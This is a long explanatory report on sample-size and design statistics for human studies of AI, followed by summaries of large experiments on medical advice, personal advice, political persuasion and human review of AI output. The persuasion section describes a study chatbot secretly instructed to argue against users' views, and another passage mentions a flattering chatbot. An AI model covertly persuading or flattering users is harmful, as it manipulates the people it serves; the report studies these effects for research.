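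A small study may miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that a system is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which counts as evidence of safety only if the data rule out effects beyond limits set in advance. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside those limits. With 400 people, the interval extends about 8 points on each side of the estimate, so the study cannot show that a difference is smaller than 5 points. That would take more than 1,000 people, even if the two arms had the same score.

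### Tasks are a sample too

The calculations so far assume that each person gives one answer. In most crowd tests, everyone does several tasks, and a different choice of tasks would have given a different average. A simple model treats each score as the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + person effect + task effect + rest

The person effect is how much better or worse someone does than other people, and the task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than other tasks. The rest includes luck and any special knack a person has for a particular task. If n people all do the same k tasks, then

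variance of the average = σ²(person)/n + σ²(task)/k + σ²(rest)/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the person variance is 0.04, the task variance is 0.04 and the remaining variance is 0.16. These add up to 0.24, the variance of a yes-or-no score when 60% of answers are right.

| People | Tasks | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 0.082 |
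| 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 0.082 |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 0.033 |

With only six tasks, recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the standard error. It would still be 0.082 with infinitely many people, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. A researcher who left out the task term would report a standard error of 0.008 for 1,000 people, about a tenth of the correct value.

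Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) argue in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that psychologists often make this mistake. They argue that it leads psychologists to report effects that other tasks would not reproduce, and that it probably explains many failed replications. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets (the faces, words or other items that participants respond to).

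In an experiment with 1,621 participants and 65,840 answers, people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data, treating the questions as a sample. The finding held for two tasks in which people judged whether a text was positive or negative, but not for logical reasoning questions from the law-school entrance test. For those questions, tens of thousands of answers were not enough to show that the advantage would hold with new questions.

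Nobody has a list of everything people will ask a chatbot, so researchers can rarely draw tasks at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that the calculation should still include the task term, because the researchers could have chosen other tasks. This justifies a wider margin of error, but it does not make handpicked tasks representative. If a developer tests only short factual questions, even a large number of them, the result may not apply to long documents.

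### Comparing arms that do the same tasks

When both arms do the same tasks, a hard task lowers both averages and largely cancels out of the comparison. What remains is how much the AI's effect differs from task to task. With n people in each arm,

variance of the difference = 2σ²(person)/n + σ²(effect across tasks)/k + 2σ²(rest)/(nk)

Suppose the AI's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks, and the other variances are as before. With a budget of 6,000 answers, the standard error is 0.044 with 500 people per arm on 6 tasks, 0.043 with 50 people per arm on 60 tasks, and 0.034 with 200 people per arm on 15 tasks. The advice to use more tasks and fewer people therefore applies much more strongly to measuring how well people perform than to comparing two systems.

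A comparison with too few tasks can still have low power, even with many participants. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) calculated the power of online experiments on how people produce words. For one effect, 90 items and 45 participants gave more than 80% power. With 40 items, reaching 80% power required at least 55 to 60 participants, and with 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

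Different participants can do different tasks. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 people who each respond to 15 items. The study covers 15 items in total if everyone sees the same ones, and 450 if each person sees a different set. Using 450 items gives the study more statistical power but may be impractical. As a compromise, researchers can split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for 45 in total.

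Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further towards the choice they were already leaning to. Their 1,500 participants each did ten tasks, randomly chosen from 30 that earlier researchers had assembled, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks that suited their hypothesis. On average, the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Individually, 10 tasks showed at least weak evidence of this, one showed people moving apart, and 19 were unclear. A study with a single task could have reached any of these conclusions.

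Each new participant also adds a fixed overhead, such as the time for a tutorial. *Power contours* (2019) suggests choosing the design that reaches 80% power with the smallest N × (k + c), where N is the number of people, k is the number of trials per person and c is the overhead per person, measured in trials. A long tutorial therefore favours fewer people who each do more trials.

Researchers who want to rate individuals, for example to choose overseers, need many tasks for a different reason. They have to separate a person's ability from luck and from a knack for particular tasks. Peh and colleagues use a measure of how dependable a score is, which in its simplest form is

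dependability = σ²(person) ÷ [σ²(person) + σ²(rest)/k]

With the variances above, it is 0.60 for 6 tasks, 0.80 for 16 and 0.94 for 60. With only six tasks, much of the ranking would be due to chance. Peh and colleagues add that the AI's own randomness is another source of error, because two people who type the same request can get replies of different quality. In a crowd test with live chats, this randomness averages out over many conversations. If researchers instead generate one reply per task and show it to everyone, an unusually good or bad reply affects every participant, and researchers can reduce this error only by using more tasks or more replies per task.

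Studies in which people rate AI output rather than work with it must also balance the number of people against the number of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for differences between raters made apparent differences between systems less certain, and that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to regain precision. Whether a study needs more people or more items depends on which vary more, so a pilot should measure the variation in both.

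### Adjusting for a baseline

When carry-over rules out a within-person design, researchers can still account for some of the differences in people's ability by testing them beforehand and using regression to adjust their later scores. If the earlier score correlates at r with the later one, the adjustment multiplies the variance between people's scores by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 cuts this variance roughly in half, which improves precision almost as much as doubling the number of people, but a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%.

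Subtracting the baseline from the later score is less reliable. If the two scores have the same variance and correlation r, their difference has 2(1 − r) times that variance, so subtracting makes the estimate less precise whenever r is below 0.5.

Researchers must measure the baseline before the AI can affect it. Random assignment then keeps the comparison fair, and adjusting for the baseline only makes it more precise. Without random assignment, the adjustment removes only the differences that the baseline measures. Adjusting for a quiz score, for example, would not account for how keen people are on AI.

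A baseline test without AI may also be a weak predictor of how well people work with AI. Riedl and Weidmann modelled the ChatBench data with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. Among people who had answered six questions alone, they estimated a correlation of 0.64 between the two abilities. Suppose that correlation holds and participants answer three questions alone, then nine with a chatbot. Suppose also that in both rounds the variance between people is 0.04 and the remaining variance is 0.16 per answer. Adjusting for the first round would then remove only about 12% of the variance between people's scores in the chatbot round. Twenty baseline questions would remove about 24%, and a perfect measure of solo ability would remove about 28%. A practice round with a standard chatbot might predict scores better, but it would also train people for the test.

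Researchers can also balance a trait across the arms of an experiment if they know about it before the experiment starts. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested grouping people by their experience with AI and then assigning them at random within each group. This prevents a small study from putting most of the experienced users in one arm by chance.

### Reweighting to a known population

When a sample has the wrong mix of people, researchers can reweight it. They calculate the average for each group and combine the averages using the groups' shares of the population:

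reweighted average = sum of (population share × group average)

Suppose 80% of a sample use chatbots every week, but only 40% of the target population do. Weekly users catch 50% of the errors and the others catch 30%. The sample average is 46%, but reweighting to match the population gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because the 200 less frequent users now provide 60% of the answer. Each of them has a weight of 3, while each weekly user has a weight of 0.5. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

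(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

This gives 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500, so the reweighted sample of 1,000 is about as precise as a random sample of 500. If the sample had included only 20 of the less frequent users, each would have had a weight of 30, and the effective size would have been about 55.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, people who took part perform like people who did not. This is hard to check. Less frequent users who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with computers than less frequent users in general, and weighting by chatbot use cannot correct for that. Reweighting also fails if a group is missing from the sample, because that group has no average to weight.

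Researchers also need a source for the population shares. A census gives them for age and education, but not for patience or the habit of checking sources. For a product that has not been released, nobody knows the mix of future users. When the shares are unknown, researchers can report the result for each group and let readers apply their own shares. In the earlier example, the feature helped checkers by 5 points and others by 15, so the average gain is between 5 and 15 points for any mix of the two.

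### Looking for hidden types of user

Reweighting works only for traits that researchers have recorded. A latent-class model tries to infer hidden types of user from patterns in their answers. It assumes that each person belongs to one of K classes and that each class has its own chance of giving each answer:

probability of a set of answers = sum over classes of (class share × product of that class's answer probabilities)

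A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that best fit the data, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class.

Suppose 30% of people are checkers who catch each seeded error with probability 0.8, and everyone else catches each one with probability 0.2. On average, people catch 38% of the errors. If the test contains one error per person, the data would look the same as if everyone had a 38% chance of catching it, so no model could detect the two types. With five errors per person, about 10% of people would catch all five, compared with 0.8% if everyone had the same 38% chance. Someone who caught four of the five would have a 96% probability of being a checker.

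Multiplying the probabilities assumes local independence, which means that within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Two nearly identical questions break this assumption, because people who get one right tend to get the other right whatever their class. The fitted model may then include a spurious class that accounts for the overlap.

Researchers must also decide how many classes to use. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorted survey respondents by their answers to nine questions, used statistical tests to judge whether another class was worth adding. Each final class also had to make sense and include more than 5% of the sample. The paper then checked all 36 pairs of questions for signs that local independence had failed. The 5% rule prevents researchers from reading meaning into a handful of odd answers, but it could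 hide a rare type of user who relies on AI in a dangerous way.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, used a related method for ratings on a scale. From surveys in China and the United States, they identified six trust profiles, each a different combination of emotional trust, trust in the AI's competence, belief in its good intentions and perceived risk. Researchers would need a separate test to learn whether people with different profiles catch different numbers of errors.

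The classes may not be real types. If the habit of checking varies smoothly from person to person, a latent-class model will still divide people into classes and estimate each class's share. Riedl and Weidmann avoid classes by treating such traits as matters of degree. In the advice experiment, they found that on some tasks people varied nearly as much in their tendency to defer to the AI as in their judgement. A very deferential person will look accurate with a good AI and inaccurate with a bad one, so a single accuracy score can mix a person's skill with the quality of the AI.

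### Differences between groups

Researchers often want to know whether an AI system helps some groups more than others, such as new users more than experienced ones. This takes far more people than measuring the average effect. In a study with N people, two equal arms and two groups of equal size,

standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

standard error of the difference between the groups' effects = 4σ ÷ √N

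The standard error of the difference in effect between two halves of a sample is twice that of the average effect, because researchers have to estimate an effect in each half and subtract one from the other. They need four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the average effect. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, they need sixteen times as many to detect it as reliably.

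| Effect on new users | Effect on experienced users | Average effect | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 0 points | 14 points | 28 points | 400 |
| 21 points | 7 points | 14 points | 14 points | 1,600 |
| 17.5 points | 10.5 points | 14 points | 7 points | 6,400 |

The table shows how many people a study needs for 80% power to detect each difference when σ is 0.5. In all three cases, 400 people are enough to detect the average effect. Gelman considers a difference half as large as the average effect a reasonable default, but in a 2023 follow-up he stresses that the factor of sixteen depends on this assumption. If a feature works for one group and does nothing for another, a study large enough to detect the average effect is also large enough to detect the difference.

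The number of people needed rises further when one group is small, by a factor of 2.8 if new users are only 10% of the sample. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting equal numbers of new and experienced users, then reweighting them when calculating the overall average.

Searching an ordinary study for group differences produces misleading results. If a study has 80% power to detect the average effect, it has only 10% power to detect a group difference half that size. Gelman calculates that the estimates that reach significance would on average be more than three times too large. If researchers run 20 independent tests for group differences that do not exist, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Strict corrections for multiple tests reduce this risk, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can also hide real dangers, and recommend reporting both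 corrected and uncorrected results, with confidence intervals.

Effects on individuals are harder still to measure, because we never see how a person in one arm would have done in the other. Riedl and Weidmann collected answers with and without AI from the same 667 people, and their statistical model gave no credible evidence that AI harmed any one of them on average. But each person answered only a few questions, and the model pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average, so it could easily miss a few people who did slightly worse because of the AI.

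### When nobody fails

Some crowd tests end without a single failure, such as a participant following dangerous advice. The usual standard error is then zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

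upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 300 people finds no cases of an event, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 1%. For 20 people, the limit is 14%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of people tested. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

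Showing that a failure is very rare takes many trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 300 people has a 74% chance of producing no failures. Even when a model is tested alone, one that gives no harmful replies to 520 test prompts could still have a harmful-reply rate of 0.57%, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

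These bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty people who each do ten tasks provide 300 answers. But if failure depends mainly on the person, those answers are worth closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the upper bound is nearly 10% instead of 1%. Test prompts that are easier than real requests also make the bound too low, and no formula can correct for that.

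A low overall bound can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 2% of users are especially likely to follow bad advice, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if none of the six fails, the 95% upper bound on the group's failure rate is 39%.

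## Large experiments on how people use AI help

### Repeated use of an email feature

People who use an AI feature every day form habits around it, and those habits may no longer suit the feature once it gets better or worse. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed HINT to study this before a feature is released, by having a crowd use it several times in a row. They ran eight tests on two AI features for an email program and recruited 50 people for each test. They kept 313 people for analysis, between 30 and 44 per test.

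One feature flagged messages that mentioned an event, such as a meeting, and participants had to tag every such message in an inbox of about 40. The other ranked search results, and participants had to find one particular message among 80. Everyone did two sessions without AI and then four with it, and the researchers set the AI's accuracy in each session. The event detector found 50% of the events at its worse setting and 80% at its better one, and the same percentages of its flags were right. The search feature ranked the right message about tenth at its worse setting and first at its better one.

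In four of the tests, the AI's accuracy rose or fell halfway through the sessions that used it. Among people using the search feature, trust, confidence and willingness to use it again went up when it improved and down when it got worse. People using the event detector responded when it got worse but showed no similar response when it improved. One of them wrote, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it."

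Chen and colleagues suggest that people can immediately tell whether a search has found what they wanted, but people who have stopped looking at event suggestions will not notice when the suggestions become more accurate. If so, a company that releases a weak feature and fixes it later may not win back its early users. Testing the fixed version on new users would not reveal this problem.

Two more tests compared an erratic search feature with a steady one. The erratic version put the right message either first or about tenth, at random from one query to the next, and the steady version always put it about third. Both groups were about equally accurate. Users of the erratic version opened more messages, even though it ranked the right message higher on average. Users of the steady version needed fewer queries as they went on, while users of the erratic version improved little. An offline test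 that measured only average quality would have scored the erratic version higher.

In the last two tests, the event detector's accuracy stayed constant, low for one group and high for the other. Only the sessions without AI showed that these two groups had unequal starting points, even though the recruitment rules were the same for both. Chen and colleagues were recruiting for several tests at once, and they suspect that the most attentive workers had already gone to another test. Randomly assigning people from a single pool would have prevented that kind of imbalance.

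The sessions without AI could not fully correct for the imbalance. The group with the better detector gained more, but a group that starts unusually low, partly by chance, tends to improve anyway. With 75 people across the two groups, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

Chen and colleagues also showed reports from these tests to 13 people who develop AI features at a large software company. Nine said they would use HINT on their own work, mainly because it would give them evidence from real people before release. Among the doubters, a program manager weighed the cost of human testing against the hours spent building the system. A machine-learning scientist on a recommendation service pointed out that crowd workers can't judge a personal recommendation because they don't know the user's circumstances.

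Judging by the pay, a HINT test took no more than about 40 minutes on average, so it could measure how people react to a change within one sitting but not what they do after a month. ChatBench, a later experiment, had more people but also took place in one sitting. By 2026, researchers had followed thousands of chatbot users for several weeks.

### Medical advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the Oxford trial of medical advice, which was large enough to compare three chatbots with the sources people already use. The researchers gave participants written scenarios to treat as their own. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling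 an ambulance, and to name the medical conditions behind their choice.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the second group's list.

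The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searched the internet before replying). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked on up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

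The models did well when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario and asked for the conditions, but less well when asked for the course of action.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned a relevant condition in chats with participants | Chose the right course of action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
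| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In each chatbot arm, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control arm did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, a lead of about 13 percentage points. It did about as well as the chatbot arms on the course of action. People in every arm tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

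The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, and people often left it out of their answers even when a chatbot had mentioned it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later.

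Two people given the headache scenario described their symptoms to GPT-4o in similar words. It correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain and something a doctor would have asked about.

People also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were on the list, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

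The course of action matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, since someone can go to the right place for care without knowing what is wrong. Bean and colleagues found no significant difference on that measure between any chatbot arm and the control arm. But the margin of error for each comparison is nearly ±6 percentage points, so a chatbot could still have helped or harmed a few people in every hundred.

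That margin and the article's chi-square tests assume that the 600 responses in each arm are independent. The article describes no adjustment for the roughly 1,100 people who gave two responses, or for all the responses coming from ten scenarios. Ignoring the repeated responses makes little difference, because even if each person's two answers were always both right or both wrong, the standard error would grow by only about 41%, and the control arm's lead in naming conditions would still be about four standard errors.

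The small number of scenarios is a bigger problem, and recruiting more people would barely help. People in all four arms worked on the same ten scenarios, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but a chatbot may help with some illnesses and mislead people about others. If its effect varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, the control arm's 13-point lead would be more than three standard errors and would probably hold for other scenarios of the same kind. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the lead would be just under two standard errors and might not appear with ten different illnesses.

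In the trial of 1,298 people, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, while people using them did so about a third of the time. A study of 30 people would have been enough to detect a gap that wide, but the comparison with the control arm needed hundreds. That comparison is more useful for deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot, because most patients would otherwise use a search engine.

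The task also differed from real illness in ways that adding participants would not have changed. Participants read about symptoms they did not have, so they felt none of the pain or fear that might make a real patient describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions that people may already know something about. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting patients at risk, and recommend moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed on the written ones.

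Tests without human users would not have predicted the results. Where fewer than 20% of a model's users answered correctly, the model often scored above 80% on medical-exam questions about the same conditions. Language models playing patients also predicted users' results poorly.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so they tested models that are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could fix one of the two failures, but people might still struggle to pick the right condition from its suggestions.

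### Personal advice, weeks later

The Oxford participants never had to act on the advice they got. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial to find out whether people follow advice from AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) recruited 2,302 British adults. Each spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, most of them about a problem of their own with health, work or relationships. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked them whether they had followed the advice and how they were feeling. About 95% came back for this follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between arms.

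The trial had nine arms. Eight of them covered every combination of three features of the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal details that the participant had given in a questionnaire. Each feature was present for half of the people in these eight arms, so the researchers could use everyone in these arms to estimate each effect instead of dividing them among three smaller experiments. People in the ninth arm, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

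At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Both figures may overstate the chatbot's influence. Luettgau and colleagues relied on self-reports, and some people may have exaggerated to please the researchers. Others may have done what they already planned to do. For example, a person who already meant to speak to her manager would count as having followed the advice if the chatbot recommended it.

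People did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. A language model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice in each conversation was, and more than 60% of people reported following the advice even in the highest categories. Luettgau and colleagues could not ethically assign people serious problems, so they cannot tell whether high stakes don't affect how people treat advice or people with serious problems differ in other ways.

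Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The standard error is about 2 points, so the difference is barely statistically significant. A study with 80% power to detect a 4-point difference would need about 3,400 people. Luettgau and colleagues based their sample size on similar studies and did no formal power calculation. The trial was far too small to detect whether one feature changed another's effect by a few points.

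The sample was also large enough to measure rare harmful replies. A second model checked each reply before the participant saw it and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the blocked replies and judged that 22 of the 2,302 participants, just under 1%, would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful message. A study of 100 people would probably have found one such case or none. Instructions that stressed safety did not measurably reduce the number of harmful replies, but 22 people are too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

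For measuring the effect on well-being, the follow-up mattered more than the large sample. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. Without the follow-up, researchers might have concluded that advice from a chatbot does harm. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. The difference on the trial's combined scale of well-being was then −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

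People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people in the hobby group who said they had followed theirs. This suggests that the kind of person who acts on suggestions, or claims to, also tends to report feeling better. Talking about a problem helped people no more than talking about a hobby. The trial cannot show whether the conversation itself helped, because everyone talked to a chatbot.

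Luettgau and colleagues caution that the trial covers a single short conversation, in a general sample, with harmful replies filtered out. The cases that have caused the most public alarm involve vulnerable people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. A trial of this design provides little evidence about such cases, however many people take part.

### Persuasion in surveys and in ordinary use

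Some of the largest experiments with chatbots test whether the chatbots can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat in which the model argued for one side. A typical conversation moved people about 9 points compared with a control group.

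The researchers found that giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), despite fears at the time that AI would persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. Telling a model to pack its messages with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

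Only a very large sample could reveal the small effect of personalisation. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first ratings, a study needs about 150 people to reliably detect a 9-point effect and about 68,000 to detect one of 0.43 points. With a few hundred people, the researchers could have shown that chatbots persuade, but not whether the effect of personalisation is small or large.

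Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much the AI can say in a few minutes.

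The experiment sampled persuaders as well as participants. The researchers had 56 debaters hold about 18 conversations each, which told them more about debaters in general than a thousand conversations by one debater would have. Their analysis also allowed for differences between persuaders. They estimated how persuasive individual people were in every group they tested on political opinions except professional canvassers, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

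They also tested the AI against 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

In thousands of conversations, AI had been better than experts at changing what people said or did minutes later. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

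In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid the voters to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject.

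People in one arm used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. People in the other two arms used an ordinary chatbot, and those in one of these two arms also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a yes-or-no vote, hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Both figures come from the same pool of participants, so differences between people in surveys and people in field experiments cannot explain the gap.

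The effect of hidden persuasion is so small that the 2,566 people in the final survey were barely enough to detect it. Detecting it reliably would take about 5,600 people, while about 60 would be enough to detect the effect of the open conversation. But no survey experiment of any size could have shown how seldom a chatbot gets the chance to persuade. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion arm to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service in all three arms, and by the end the share had risen to 60%.

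Rarity only partly explains the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion moved the people it reached by only 0.068 of a standard deviation. A passing mention is also weaker than a full argument, and sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden arm, compared with 212 in the open arm.

The comparison still somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many people in the hidden arm had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would fall from 21 points to about 8, still far more than 1.

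Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it and because it comes up easily in talk about work and money, so they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they kept the hidden arguments mild to avoid suspicion, and a company could use stronger ones. Even with mild arguments, people in the hidden-persuasion arm rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group.

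## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Large experiments on advice and persuasion show how AI changes what people do, but oversight depends on people correcting the AI when it is wrong. Most experiments on whether people do this have asked them to review a single prediction or recommendation. In 2026, researchers also tested people supervising AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and leave much more to check.

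### People who review predictions

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national mathematics test. Just over half of the participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 teenagers, such as the family's socio-economic status, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. By random assignment, 108 participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

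The people who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them, which made their predictions slightly worse. They were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for the people who could change nothing. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller adjustments to the ones with the largest errors.

These participants had little chance of doing better, because they saw only the facts that the model had used. If a teenager whose profile suggested a high score did badly on the day, the model's estimate would be far too high, but nothing in the profile would show it. The result is stronger evidence that reviewers add little when they have no extra information than that they are careless.

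Letting people adjust the estimates made them more willing to use the model. They chose it over the human adviser 73% of the time, versus 66% when they could not adjust the estimates, and they were more confident in their predictions. If a model is much more accurate than the staff who use it, an organisation may gain more from their greater willingness to use it than it loses through bad adjustments. This experiment showed no such gain because the model and the human adviser were equally accurate.

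Overseers can also know that a system is flawed and follow it anyway. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done many sums or repaid a lot.

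About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They followed neither closely, but the advice still changed who they chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also shifted their choices away from Italian applicants. Their own preferences influenced them equally in all three groups, so professionals who preferred German applicants still favoured them when advised by the fair model.

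The researchers had disclosed the bias, so the experiment tested whether people would act on a known flaw, not whether they would notice one. The professionals also had a financial reason not to correct the bias, because the generic model was more accurate. In the researchers' own checks, it predicted performance correctly about 92% of the time, compared with about 85% for the fair model. In later interviews, some professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

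Even a willing overseer would struggle to correct this kind of bias case by case, because choosing one man over one woman may be reasonable and the pattern appears only across many decisions. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, therefore recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time.

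### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Whether a reviewer helps depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, but worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

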